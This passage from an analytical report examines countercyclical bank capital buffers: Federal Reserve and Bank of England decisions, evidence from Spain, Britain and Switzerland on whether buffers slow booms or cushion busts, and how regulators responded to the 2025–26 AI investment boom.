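None of these documents shows the White House or Congress telling the board how to vote on the buffer. But politicians had influenced the decision indirectly, by choosing the people who made it. President Trump had appointed Quarles, Clarida and Bowman to the board and promoted Powell to chair. His administration wanted lighter financial regulation, and Powell and Quarles were already easing some of the rules adopted after 2008.

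Brainard voted against the majority nine times in 2019, on the buffer and on changes to stress tests, large banks' plans for their own failure, and other safeguards. The dispute over the buffer was therefore part of a broader disagreement about regulation. In April 2018 she had already argued that if the board weakened the permanent requirements, it should make up the difference with the buffer.

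James's dissertation, *Tamers of Finance* (2023), compares financial regulation in the United States and Japan. It argues that politicians impose their own preferences when the public is paying attention, and that the regulators' outlook matters more when it is not. American regulators imposed very strict rules after the 2008 crisis and began to loosen them at the margins in 2017, when public interest had faded.

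If James is right, independence can protect officials from instructions without freeing their decisions from politics. A president who wants less restraint can appoint people who sincerely believe that less is needed. Those appointees would then make honest arguments about risk, as Quarles did in his speeches. It would be unfair to dismiss his arguments because of who appointed him, but naive to treat the 4 to 1 vote as purely technical.

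RegReport's *CCyB ‘well designed’ to handle next economic downturn, Fed governor asserts* (2020) shows that Brainard was still making the case for the buffer in February 2020. The pandemic reached American markets within weeks. Companies struggled to borrow, and the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds for the first time. It had no countercyclical buffer to release. But the shock came from a virus rather than excessive lending, and the large banks remained well capitalised, so the episode did not settle the argument for either side.

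The Federal Reserve (2020) kept the buffer rate at zero again that December, and it was still zero at the end of 2024. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, but with about $209bn of assets it was too small for the buffer to apply. A column in American Banker repeated the fear that raising the buffer would alarm markets. It suggested scrapping the buffer and instead raising the minimum capital that large banks must hold because of their stress tests.

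More than eight years at zero is stronger evidence of a high threshold than of a board that repeatedly ignored its own rule. Brainard had explained that the framework's criteria should produce a positive rate about a third of the time, which looks hard to reconcile with so long a period at zero. But financial conditions change slowly, so the eight annual decisions were not independent, and one long period of moderate risk could account for most of them.

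### Britain's increase and reversal

Several other authorities used the buffer during the same years. The table sets their decisions beside the American ones.

| Country | Who decided | First increase announced | Rate after release in 2020 | Rate at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Committee in the central bank | 0.5%, March 2016 | 0% | 2% |
| Switzerland (home loans only) | Government, on the central bank's proposal | 1%, February 2013 | 0% | 2.5% |
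| Norway | Finance ministry; central bank from 2021 | 1%, December 2013 | 1% | 2.5% |
| Sweden | Financial regulator | 1%, September 2014 | 0% | 2% |
| United States | Central bank's board | None | 0% | 0% |

In March 2016, Britain's Financial Policy Committee announced its first increase in the countercyclical buffer, to 0.5%. Banks were to have a year to meet the new rate. The committee had adopted a neutral rate of around 1% and judged that the long recovery from the 2008 crisis was over, but it did not claim to see a dangerous boom.

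Banks never had to meet the 0.5% rate, because the committee cut it back to zero in July, a month after the country voted to leave the European Union. The committee estimated that the cut would free £5.7bn of capital and allow banks to lend up to £150bn more. The expected recession did not happen. By mid-2017 consumer credit was growing at about 10% a year, and the committee restored the 0.5% rate that June. In November it announced a rise to 1%.

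The committee was using the buffer for its main purpose when it reversed course in 2016, though the reversal could look like a failure of nerve. It resumed tightening within a year, and the 0.5% requirement took effect about 15 months later than first planned. If a recession had followed the referendum, the same decision would probably have looked wise.

The later increases tightened overall requirements by less than the rise in the buffer rate. Quarles noted that the committee had partly offset its 1% rate by adjusting other capital requirements. When the committee announced a rise to 2% in December 2019, regulators again planned reductions elsewhere, so that banks' total ability to absorb losses would stay broadly the same. Much of the British buffer therefore made capital requirements more flexible rather than stricter.

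The committee released the whole buffer in March 2020, before banks had to meet the 2% rate. In December 2021 it announced a return to 1%, and in July 2022 a return to 2%, where the rate then stayed. The law requires the committee to seek consensus before it votes, so its record, unlike the American one, rarely identifies opponents. A Treasury official attends its meetings but cannot vote. The published reasons suggest that the committee based its decisions on its judgement of risk, and they do not show ministers blocking an increase.

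### Switzerland's buffer for mortgages

Switzerland faced a more familiar kind of boom, with mortgage debt and house prices growing quickly. Interest rates were very low, partly because the central bank was trying to stop the franc from rising, and raising them would have pushed the franc up. In February 2013 the central bank therefore proposed a buffer that applied only to loans on Swiss homes. The government agreed, set the rate at 1% and doubled it less than a year later.

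The buffer required little extra capital for each mortgage. If a mortgage of 500,000 francs has a risk weight of 35%, it counts as 175,000 francs of risk-weighted assets. A 1% buffer then requires 1,750 francs of extra capital, and a 2% buffer requires 3,500. Several studies have tried to determine whether this was enough to slow mortgage lending.

Banks could plausibly object that the stricter rules they had adopted for themselves in 2012, including a minimum down payment, had had little time to work, but the government tightened anyway. It released the buffer in March 2020, then reintroduced it at 2.5% in January 2022, with effect from that September. The requirement was still in force at the end of 2024.

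The elected government that made these decisions was unusually secure. Parliament elects Switzerland's seven ministers for four years and cannot remove them in between, and the public does not vote for them directly. The central bank's proposal also gave them expert support for an unpopular step. The Swiss case therefore supports the idea that officials need protection from short-term politics to restrain a boom, but it shows that a government can sometimes provide that protection itself.

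### Tightening close to elections in Norway and Sweden

Norway's finance ministry announced a 1% buffer in December 2013, on the central bank's advice. Household debt was high and house prices had risen for years. The ministry raised the rate to 2.5% in three more steps, announcing the last in December 2018. House prices fell during 2017, but an increase to 2% still took effect at the end of that year. In March 2020 the ministry cut the rate to 1% instead of zero.

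Three months before the election of September 2021, Norway's finance ministry announced an increase in the buffer to 1.5%. The central bank took over the decision that September and had announced a return to 2.5% by March 2022. Household debt was again one of the reasons. Norway tightened under both a minister and a central bank, and the same experts provided the analysis throughout.

Sweden gave its financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, the power to set the buffer. The regulator announced a 1% rate in September 2014, days before a general election, and later raised it in stages to 2.5%, citing the growth of household debt. It released the buffer in 2020, then began rebuilding it, and in June 2022 announced an increase to 2%, less than three months before another election.

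These dates matter because Müller found no tightening of sectoral capital requirements in the quarter before an election. Authorities in Norway and Sweden did raise the countercyclical buffer in the three months before an election, which shows that some authorities will tighten when an election is close. Their decisions do not contradict Müller's results, since the buffer is a different tool and some of the later increases only restored what authorities had released in the pandemic.

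The British dates are more ambiguous. The committee announced one increase 19 days after the election of June 2017 and another four days after the election of December 2019. It might have been waiting for the elections to pass, or it might have been following its usual schedule, since both announcements came with its regular summer and winter reports.

Sweden had more trouble with mortgage rules than with the buffer. In 2014 Finansinspektionen proposed to make new borrowers pay down their loans. It withdrew the plan in April 2015 after an appeal court questioned whether the regulator had the legal power to impose it. Parliament changed the law, and the requirement took effect in June 2016. The regulator was willing to act, and the delay came from its unclear mandate rather than from a minister's pressure or a dispute about the danger.

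### What chosen cases can prove

Well-documented cases can disprove sweeping claims. In Norway and Switzerland, elected governments raised capital requirements during a boom. The Federal Reserve, an independent central bank, had the power to do the same but declined, even after one of its own members made a detailed case for using it. In Ireland, the regulator failed even though the dangerous loans were simple and visible.

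These cases cannot be used to estimate how often authorities tighten, delay or refuse. Writers tend to choose disasters, clear successes and open disagreements, because these make good stories and leave plenty of documents. An authority that met every quarter and correctly found nothing wrong attracts little attention. A fairer sample would include every country where credit growth exceeded a set threshold, selected without regard to what its authority did or how the boom ended.

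These case histories cannot show what a different decision would have achieved. The United States, Germany and Sweden differ in their banks, housing markets and existing rules, as well as in who sets the buffer. A higher American buffer rate in 2019 might have been a sensible precaution or an unnecessary cost. The pandemic struck before an ordinary recession could test either view.

The documents also record arguments better than pressure. Brainard and Quarles published their reasons, but a minister can privately ask a regulator to wait, and a cautious official may wait without being asked. Public reasons about risk are therefore weak evidence that politics played no part. Inquiries can uncover more, as the Irish one did, but governments usually order them only after a crash, so the pressure behind a harmless delay is likely to stay hidden.

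## Whether tighter requirements slow a boom or only prepare banks for its end

If the Federal Reserve had raised the buffer in 2019, as Brainard wanted, the largest American banks would have needed more capital, but heavily indebted companies might not have borrowed any less. Simple comparisons between countries are little help here, because authorities tend to tighten when credit is already growing fast. Tight rules and rapid lending then appear together in the data even if the rules slow lending.

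A better method is to compare banks within one country that the same regulator treated differently, or that one rule affected to different degrees. If the banks whose requirements rose most cut their lending more than the others, the increase is the likely cause. Researchers have made such comparisons in Spain, Britain and Switzerland.

### Spanish firms switched banks

Spain introduced dynamic provisioning in 2000. Each bank compared its current provisions for bad loans with the average over the last lending cycle. When current provisions were lower, as in a boom, the bank paid the difference into a fund, and when they were higher, it drew the fund down. Every bank used the same formula, but the amount depended on the kinds of loans it had made. The new provisions averaged 0.26% of a bank's total assets. For a bank whose risk-weighted assets are half its total assets, that is equivalent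 to a buffer of about 0.5%.

*Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012) uses the loan register of Spain's central bank, which records nearly every business loan above €6,000. Many Spanish firms borrow from several banks, so the paper compares the credit that one firm received from two banks with different new requirements. A firm that wants to expand will ask both banks for more, so a difference in how much they lend probably comes from the banks rather than the firm's demand.

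An extra provision of 0.1% of assets reduced the growth of a bank's credit to the same firm by about 4 percentage points between early 2000 and mid-2001. This is more than a bank would need to restore its capital ratio. A bank with €100 of loans and €6 of capital that sets aside €0.10 could do so by shrinking its lending by less than 2%. But the estimate counts every loan equally, so it mostly reflects small banks' loans to small firms, which fell the most.

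The firms' total borrowing hardly changed. After two quarters, firms whose banks had to set aside an extra 0.1% of assets had about 1% less credit than other firms, and after three quarters the difference had disappeared. The researchers found no effect on firms' assets, employment or survival. They concluded that the provisions "did little to stop the credit boom", because firms had moved to other banks.

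That conclusion depends partly on how much the Spanish requirement varied between banks. A uniform buffer might restrain borrowing more, because firms could not escape it by moving to a bank with a lower one. Still, Spain shows how easily firms can replace a lender during a boom, when most banks are keen to lend.

### Larger cuts in Britain

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23%. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studies 132 changes in these ratios. The regulator based the ratios mostly on how a bank was organised and how well its systems worked, and paid little attention to how fast it was lending. Banks' loan losses did not predict the changes either. It is therefore reasonable to treat the changes as a cause of what happened to lending afterwards.

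When a bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, growth in its lending to non-financial businesses fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. Banks met the higher requirement mainly by limiting lending, and there was no sign that they raised more capital.

The British figures are probably an upper estimate of the countercyclical buffer's effect, for two reasons. A bank is at a disadvantage against its rivals when only its own requirement rises, as Aiyar and colleagues point out, but the buffer raises the requirement for all of them. A British bank that fell below its minimum also risked severe intervention, whereas a bank that falls short of the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

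### Slightly dearer mortgages in Switzerland

The Swiss buffer of 2013 is a closer test because it was the first use of the Basel tool. *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing* (Basten 2020) uses data in which several banks responded to the same household's application. This rules out the possibility that different banks attracted different borrowers.

After the buffer came in, banks that specialised in mortgages or had little spare capital raised their mortgage rates by 0.08 percentage points more than other banks. That is 400 francs a year on a mortgage of 500,000 francs. The buffer required 1,750 francs of extra capital for such a mortgage, which would cost the bank only about 105 francs a year if shareholders expect 10% and other funding costs 4%. But the buffer also applied to existing mortgages, and banks could not pass that cost on to those borrowers, so new customers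 may have covered part of it.

Basten found no evidence that banks refused applicants outright. The more affected banks grew their mortgage lending more slowly and added more capital, which made them safer. However, the abstract of *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing* reports that mortgage growth across the whole market did not slow significantly. Some lending had moved from stretched banks to stronger ones, which improved stability but would have done little to cool the housing market. Price increases were no larger for households borrowing a high share of the home's value, who are usually riskier customers.

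Banks also changed the kinds of loans they made. *The countercyclical capital buffer and the composition of bank lending* (2022) found that the Swiss buffer on mortgages was associated with faster growth in the same banks' commercial lending. The 2016 version found the increase especially in loans to small firms, which also paid higher interest rates and fees. An official might welcome this shift if the only concern was house prices, but would not if the concern was total debt.

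### How lending escapes a rule

Leakage is the movement of an activity to firms, markets or countries that a rule does not cover. The British requirements applied to British-owned banks and to foreign banks' subsidiaries, which are separate companies under British supervision. They did not apply to foreign banks' branches, which are legally part of the parent bank and followed the capital rules of its home country. The data include 173 such branches in Britain and 104 regulated banks.

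When regulated banks cut lending, their customers could go to a branch in the same city. Aiyar and colleagues estimated that when tighter requirements reduced regulated banks' lending by 1%, the branches increased theirs by about 3%. The average branch lent £630m, compared with £9.5bn for the average regulated bank. Together the branches lent about 11% as much as the regulated banks, so a 3% increase in their lending replaced about a third of a 1% cut by the regulated banks.

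A third is probably a minimum, because some borrowers could also have turned to lenders abroad or issued bonds. What an authority can do about leakage depends on who takes over the lending:

| Where the lending goes | How the authority can widen the rule |
|---|---|
| Local branch of a foreign bank | Ask the bank's home regulator to apply the same rate |
| Leasing or finance company owned by a bank | Apply the requirement to the whole banking group |
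| Another kind of loan at the same bank | Replace a buffer on one sector with a buffer on all lending |
| Independent lender, such as a private fund | Limit the loan itself, whoever makes it |

The first remedy is the reciprocity already built into the Basel rules, which would have covered many of the British branches. According to Miettinen and Nier, Croatia used the second when bank-owned leasing companies began to lend more. They warn that no bank capital requirement can bind an independent lender, so an authority has to use other rules for those lenders, such as a cap on mortgages relative to the home's value.

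Caps of this kind seem to slow household borrowing. In a 2025 journal article covering 134 countries, Alam and colleagues found that tools aimed at loans significantly reduced household credit. They compared tightenings of loan-to-value caps with similar situations in which the authority had not tightened. The tightenings had a sizeable effect, but large ones had less effect per percentage point than small ones. Mortgage caps don't limit companies' borrowing from private funds or the bond market, which some AI companies use.

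Leakage does less damage to the buffer's main aim of making banks resilient. If a private fund takes over a risky loan that later fails, the fund's investors bear the loss, and the bank is safer for having stayed out. But if the bank has lent to the fund, the risk can return to the bank in a form that may be harder for a supervisor to see.

### How much a buffer can slow a boom

In the British estimates, a one-point increase in capital requirements reduced lending by about 4% to 5%, after subtracting the third of the reduction that foreign branches offset. If the effect grows in proportion, a 2.5% buffer would reduce lending by about 10% to 13%, which is a rough upper limit.

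These are one-time reductions in lending, which continued growth during a boom can offset. In Ireland, bank lending to households and businesses more than tripled relative to national income between 1997 and 2008, or 11% to 12% a year. At that pace, a 1% buffer would have delayed the boom by four to six months, and a 2.5% buffer by about a year. To hold lending down for longer, the authority would have had to keep raising the buffer. The British figures exclude loans to households, so this comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

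The effect is likely to be smaller in practice. Miettinen and Nier cite research by Bedayo and Galán, which found that buffer increases in the European Union before the pandemic had only limited and short-lived effects on lending, mostly at banks with little spare capital. Behn and colleagues found no significant overall effect from increases since the pandemic, although some firms with only one bank did lose credit. Bank profits could explain these results, since a profitable bank can meet a gradual increase by paying smaller dividends. Most banks are profitable in a boom, so they can build the buffer easily then, but doing so is unlikely to restrain lending much.

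A buffer of 1% therefore seems unlikely to slow a strong boom noticeably. A buffer of 2.5% might do so for a time if the authority raised it quickly and many banks had little capital to spare. An authority that wants to restrain a particular market would need other tools as well.

### What the models assume

Economists also study the buffer with mathematical models of the economy, but these disagree about whether capital requirements should vary at all. Hecker, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust design of countercyclical capital buffer rules*, tried the same rule in 12 models:

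requirement = normal requirement × (credit ratio / normal credit ratio)^φ

The credit ratio is credit divided by national output, and φ sets how strongly the authority reacts. Suppose the normal requirement is 10% and the credit ratio is 10% above normal. The requirement stays at 10% if φ is 0, rises to 11% if φ is 1, and rises to 12.1% if φ is 2.

For each model, the researchers looked for the φ that best steadied credit and output without changing the requirement too abruptly. The best rule did not react at all in some models and reacted aggressively in others. A rule that performed reasonably well in all 12 reacted only mildly, and it became more cautious as the researchers added models. They advise authorities to use the buffer with care when it is unclear which model is right.

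This advice is more useful for ordinary fluctuations than for a crisis. Hecker and colleagues solved the models by approximating the economy as linear around its normal state, so in them cutting the requirement by a point has an equal and opposite effect to raising it by a point. They left out models in which a shortage of bank capital limits lending only some of the time.

In a model by Lang and Menno, which Miettinen and Nier describe, the effect of a capital requirement depends on the condition of the banks. When banks are profitable, a higher requirement slightly raises their funding costs, which they add to the price of loans. When banks are short of capital, the requirement limits how much they can lend at any price. Releasing it then lets them make loans they would otherwise have refused, and the effect on lending can be about ten times as large as when banks are profitable.

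### What the capital does in a bust

The Spanish data can be used to test this idea because they cover both the boom and the crash. By the end of 2007, provision funds averaged 1.17% of banks' total assets, equivalent to a buffer of about 2.3% if risk-weighted assets are half the total. In the published version of the Spanish study, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) found that in the crash that followed, an extra percentage point of buffer raised credit to firms by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point.

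The 2012 version put the effect on credit at 10 points and the effect on employment at only 2.7, so the credit result is more dependable. In both versions, firms whose banks cut back in 2000, during the boom, found other lenders within months, but in the crash firms could not. Banks became almost 30% less likely to grant a loan to a firm that was not already a customer.

Spain also tested a release in late 2008, when the central bank reduced the minimum size of the funds from 33% to 10% of the losses that banks could expect on their loans. This mainly helped the quarter of banks with the smallest funds. Over the next year or so, their credit to a given firm grew about 9 percentage points more than other banks' credit to the same firm. But the firms that benefited most were small and had little capital of their own. Jiménez and colleagues think this is consistent with weak banks "gambling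 for resurrection", or taking more risk in the hope of recovering. A release may therefore preserve some bad loans.

Slovenia's experience is more reassuring on that point. Its authorities cut capital requirements by nearly one percentage point around the time of the 2008 crisis. According to Miettinen and Nier, Sivec and Volk found that firms received 11% more credit if their bank had an extra percentage point of capital above its requirement after the cut. The additional lending went to firms with relatively good repayment records.

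Before 2020, some researchers doubted that banks would use released capital at all, since a frightened bank might keep it. The pandemic gave them several cases to study. Miettinen and Nier review studies of Hong Kong, the euro area, the United Kingdom and the wider European Union, all of which found that releases supported lending. The effect was strongest at banks that had been close to their requirements. In the United States and Europe, banks near their limits cut lending more than others, which suggests that allowing banks to dip into a buffer is a poor substitute for releasing it. Banks were also more willing to use released capital when the authority convinced them that they would not have to rebuild it soon.

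The pandemic was in some ways an unusually favourable test, because governments guaranteed loans and supported incomes, many regulators restricted dividends, and companies were eager to borrow. Two findings suggest that the releases still had a separate effect. In the European Union, they increased lending more where loan guarantees were less generous. In Britain, they supported new mortgages, which the government's other relief schemes did not cover. But because public support kept banks' losses low, the evidence from 2020 cannot show whether banks would use released capital while losing large amounts of money. Spain and Slovenia provide better evidence on that.

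The evidence that the buffer helps in a bust is much stronger than the evidence that it slows a boom. Several research teams have found benefits in a banking crash and in a pandemic, and Spain's provisions affected firms' total borrowing in the bust but not in the boom. The amount of protection still depends on the buffer's size. Spain's provisions were equivalent to a buffer of more than 2%, and a 1% buffer would have been less than half as large. Even with those provisions, credit to the average Spanish firm fell by about a quarter in two years, and losses eventually used up the funds.

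## What financial authorities have done during the AI investment boom

Most of the evidence on capital requirements comes from booms in which banks lent to local households and firms. In the boom of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, the money pays for data centres, chips and AI companies, the largest borrowers are American, and banks are only one of several sources of finance.

### The size of the boom and where the money comes from

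In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Furman expects this to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history, but its effect on GDP is small because most of the money is spent on imports, which add to other countries' output. A lender can lose just as much on imported chips as on American ones, so the effect on GDP is a poor guide to the risk to the financial system.

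According to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026), the "hyperscalers", the technology companies that run the biggest data centres, are set to issue more than $305bn of bonds in 2026. That is almost a third of the $1tn of leveraged loans that worried Brainard in 2018, and it covers only one year's bonds from a handful of companies. These companies are much safer borrowers than those with leveraged loans, since they earn large profits from other businesses.

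AI companies also borrow in markets where less information is public. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) lists private credit (lending by investment funds), leveraged finance, and structured finance (in which investors buy claims on a particular pool of loans or assets). The committee called the pace of investment unprecedented, although AI companies' total debt was still relatively modest at the start of the year.

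Some AI investment is circular, returning to the investor as sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10bn in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10bn of sales, but the AI company has no paying customers of its own yet. If those customers never arrive, the chipmaker loses both its future sales and the value of its investment. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes it hard to gauge the real demand for AI.

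Lenders also have to guess how long the chips will stay useful. Suppose a company borrows $10bn to buy chips that it expects to rent out for $2.5bn a year over five years, or $12.5bn in total, enough to repay the loan with some interest. If newer chips make them obsolete after three years, the company collects only $7.5bn, and the lender could lose a quarter of the loan. The British committee listed the chips' useful life among the assumptions that could prove wrong, along with future demand for computing and the supply of electricity to data centres.

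The same committee also thought that AI could raise productivity and support growth for a long time, in which case many of these loans would prove sound. An authority that wanted to intervene early would have to act without knowing which outcome to expect.

### Britain's warnings and its capital decisions

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has followed the boom closely. In July 2025, Ritchie and Surane reported in *BOE to review bank capital rules for first time since 2019* that the committee had left the countercyclical buffer at 2% and would review the overall level of bank capital. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) shows that by then the committee thought share prices looked stretched and the risk of a sharp market correction had increased.

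The table shows what followed, based on the committee's publications, starting with the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) for December, and on Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) for September.

| Published | Warning | Buffer | Other decisions on bank capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI share prices "materially stretched" and AI debt rising quickly | 2% | Benchmark cut from about 14% to about 13% |
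| July 2026 | AI borrowing growing rapidly across credit markets | 2% | Plan to loosen the leverage ratio |
| September 2026 | Linked risks more likely to materialise | 2% | Consultation on the leverage ratio expected in early 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI finance "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" | 2% | Plan to lower requirements on domestic lending |

The committee never changed the buffer, and its other decisions all favoured lower requirements. It had a separate reason for each of them, some stronger than others.

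### The lower benchmark of December 2025

The benchmark is the committee's view of how much Tier 1 capital the banking system as a whole should have to hold. Tier 1 capital is mostly common equity, plus other instruments that can absorb losses. For a bank with £200bn of risk-weighted assets, a cut from 14% to 13% lowers the benchmark from £28bn to £26bn, though each bank's actual requirement differs.

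The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains the cut mainly by changes since 2015. Some banks had become less important to the financial system and so needed smaller buffers. The regulator had also required about half a percentage point of extra capital to cover gaps in how risk was measured. New international rules, due to take effect in January 2027, would improve those measurements and let it remove that extra capital. Requirements were therefore already heading towards 13%. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), banks later told the committee that the lower benchmark largely matched changes they already expected.

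Another of the committee's reasons is less convincing. Banks' average risk weights had fallen by 7.5 percentage points since the start of 2016, which the committee took as a sign that banks had become less risky. But the fall also meant that banks already held less capital for each pound they lent. The old 14% benchmark implied about £60bn less capital than it would have with the earlier weights, which could equally be a reason to leave the benchmark unchanged. By July 2026 the committee was also pointing to growth in complex and opaque lending, where risk weights are more likely to be wrong.

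The committee acknowledged that 13% was towards the lower end of the range likely to be best for long-run growth. It had chosen a fairly low benchmark in 2015 partly because it intended to use the countercyclical buffer actively, and said the benchmark would otherwise have been "materially higher". The committee cut the buffer promptly when trouble came in 2016 and 2020, but it has never raised it above its neutral rate in a boom. If it is unlikely to do so, the case for lower permanent requirements is weaker.

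The committee also relied on its 2025 stress test, in which banks came through a hypothetical severe recession with plenty of capital to spare. They had most of that spare capital because they began the test with more than the rules required, by about 2% of risk-weighted assets on average. In 2027 the committee plans to propose ways to reduce banks' incentive to hold this extra capital. If the proposals succeed, banks would hold less of the surplus that contributed most to their strong test results.

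### The leverage ratio and borrowed money in share markets

The July 2026 plan is more directly relevant to the AI boom. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without adjusting for risk. It is a backstop for cases where the risk weights are too low, and it often limits how much banks can lend to hedge funds or trade in government bonds.

The committee wanted to correct an oversight. When regulators offset its 2019 increase in the neutral rate, they did not adjust the leverage rules to match, so those rules tightened. The new package would remove the part of the leverage requirement that rises and falls with the countercyclical buffer, and change several other parts. Overall, it would lower the leverage ratio large banks must maintain by about 0.2 percentage points. It would also let the committee release more of the requirement in a crisis.

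Some members worried that the package would encourage more borrowing in financial markets, though most thought the effect would be small. The committee returned to the question in September. According to Financial News, it estimated that banks with large market businesses could increase their leverage capacity by around 5%. The committee judged that this would be a meaningful increase in leverage if the banks used all of it, and that hedge funds might borrow more to buy shares, making a sharp fall in share prices more likely.

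In June the same committee had warned of a substantial rise in borrowing in share markets, where prices had climbed most for AI companies. The leverage plan is better evidence of loosening during the boom than the lower benchmark is, because the committee itself linked the plan to one of the risks it was warning about. The plan is still a proposal, and the committee could add safeguards before it takes effect.

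### The decision of November 2026

The regulator adds to the minimum capital requirement of a British bank that lends mostly in Britain, because so many of its loans could go bad at once in a domestic recession. The 2% countercyclical buffer, which also protects against a domestic recession, applies to the same bank's British lending. On 26 November 2026, after its work on domestic lending, the committee announced that the two requirements partly overlapped, so the regulator would consult on lowering its addition to the minimum.

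Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a Dow Jones report, puts the total reduction for major banks at about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, or £1bn for a bank with £200bn of them. The proposal would lower the minimum requirement, which a bank must meet even in a crisis, and leave the buffer at 2%. A larger share of the remaining capital could therefore be released in a downturn.

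The estimates of extra lending are much larger than the amount of capital involved because, at a requirement of 13%, £1bn of capital supports about £7.7bn of risk-weighted assets, or £22bn of mortgages with a risk weight of 35%. Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reports that the wider reforms could release £175bn of lending capacity. A Reuters report in Al Bayan, *بنك إنجلترا يخفض متطلبات رأس المال للمصارف* (2026), gives about £100bn and a cut of 0.3 percentage points. The smaller figures probably cover only the change to domestic requirements, since the ratio of extra lending to the size of the cut is nearly the same in both estimates.

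Banks may not lend that much more. The committee had found in July that capital was not materially constraining lending, and by the third quarter gross lending to households and businesses was 9% higher than a year earlier. Banks could use some of the freed capital for dividends and share buybacks instead.

The committee also warned that reducing capital requirements "much further would risk financial instability", as quoted in Financial News. It argued that deeper cuts could damage growth because banks would be less able to absorb losses and markets might lose confidence in them sooner.

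### Did political pressure cause it?

Four weeks earlier, on 28 October, the finance minister, John Healey, had written to the governor of the Bank of England. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), he welcomed the review's conclusions so far and said he expected "further proposals", in particular on overlapping requirements for domestic lending. The committee then made a proposal on that subject.

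Banks had been lobbying too. Al Bayan reports growing pressure from the industry and the government, especially after taxes on banks rose. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, had proposed reforms it valued at about £250bn.

The letter was probably less important than the dates suggest. The committee had listed the overlap as a subject for review in December 2025, almost eleven months before Healey wrote. In June 2026 it scheduled its findings for the last quarter of the year, and it published them on schedule. Healey's letter refers to overlaps that had already been "identified", so he may have been asking for something that was already coming. The committee also did much less than the banks wanted, and it publicly argued against going further.

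None of this rules out earlier or less direct influence. In November 2024 the previous finance minister asked the committee to find ways for the financial sector to contribute more to growth. The committee reported back in December 2025, in the same record that announced the lower benchmark. It could have completed the review but waited to lower requirements until the risks it described had eased. The published documents do not show whether members would have chosen the same agenda and timing under a government less eager for growth.

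Some of the government's influence over the committee comes from the law. The committee's first duty is to protect financial stability, but it must also support the government's economic policy as far as that duty allows. The law does not require or authorise it to do anything that it thinks would seriously damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth. The finance minister may also make recommendations to the committee in a public letter. The committee is therefore following its mandate when it considers growth in setting capital requirements, even if the result is what ministers wanted.

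Besides pressing for looser rules, the letter tells the committee to keep strengthening investment funds and other non-bank lenders, and to study the risks in private markets. It also asks for easier access to home ownership, including through the committee's limit on mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. Müller found the clearest signs of political influence in this kind of rule, and the committee had already given lenders more room under the limit in 2025.

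### Why the buffer stayed at 2%

The committee sets the buffer according to the risk of losses on banks' British loans. In June 2026 households and companies in Britain had low debts by historical standards, and only a severe shock would have put many of them in difficulty. Banks were not holding back loans to protect their capital. Nothing that had happened in AI finance called for a higher rate under the committee's own test.

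There was still a case for raising the buffer rate. A fall in AI share prices could hurt British companies and households indirectly, by making finance more expensive or slowing the world economy, and their losses would then reach British banks. The committee itself described such a chain of events. Banks were also earning high profits, with a return on tangible equity of 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The studies of earlier increases suggest that profitable banks can build a buffer against losses with little effect on lending.

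The committee judged that a 2% buffer was enough for British banks to withstand a crash that began elsewhere, and it may be right. A higher rate would have done almost nothing to restrain the AI boom, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a British bank has £200bn of risk-weighted assets, made up of £190bn of loans to businesses and households in Britain and £10bn of loans to American AI companies. If the British buffer rate is 2% and the American rate is zero, the bank's average rate is 1.9%, and it needs £3.8bn of capital to meet it. If Britain raises its rate to 3%, the bank needs £5.7bn. The whole increase comes from the British loans, because the American rate is still zero.

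The higher British rate could even slightly encourage the bank to lend more to the AI boom. If it moved another £10bn of lending from British borrowers to American AI companies, its requirement would fall from £5.7bn to £5.4bn. This saving is small, and other considerations would matter much more to the bank.

### The euro area

The ECB sees many of the same dangers as the British committee. It warns that AI companies' share prices depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts, that these companies are taking on more debt, and that their ownership links and promises to buy from one another make the financing opaque. It does not expect banks to suffer large direct losses if AI assets fall in value, but it sees a greater risk that funds and other investors will pass some of their losses on to the banks that deal with them.

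The chapter on banks in the ECB's review cites elevated risks as a reason "to preserve resilience". The British committee gives a similar reason for keeping its buffer, but it has also lowered other requirements. The two differ partly because the ECB was giving a general assessment, while the British committee had to decide how much capital particular rules should require.

The euro area countries that raised their buffers in 2025 and 2026 usually cited growth in domestic lending or house prices, if they cited any cyclical danger at all. They were not responding to AI finance, but the higher buffers will help if an AI crash spreads to European economies.

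### The United States

The American authorities are better placed to act, because the largest AI borrowers are in the United States and foreign regulators would apply any increase in the American buffer to their own banks' loans there. But the US buffer rate was still zero when the AI investment boom accelerated.

The Federal Reserve has been changing its other capital rules. In November 2025 it and the other federal bank regulators lowered a leverage requirement for the largest banks, partly to make it easier for them to trade government bonds. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced final changes to its annual stress test, which it said would make the test more transparent and the capital requirements based on it less volatile.

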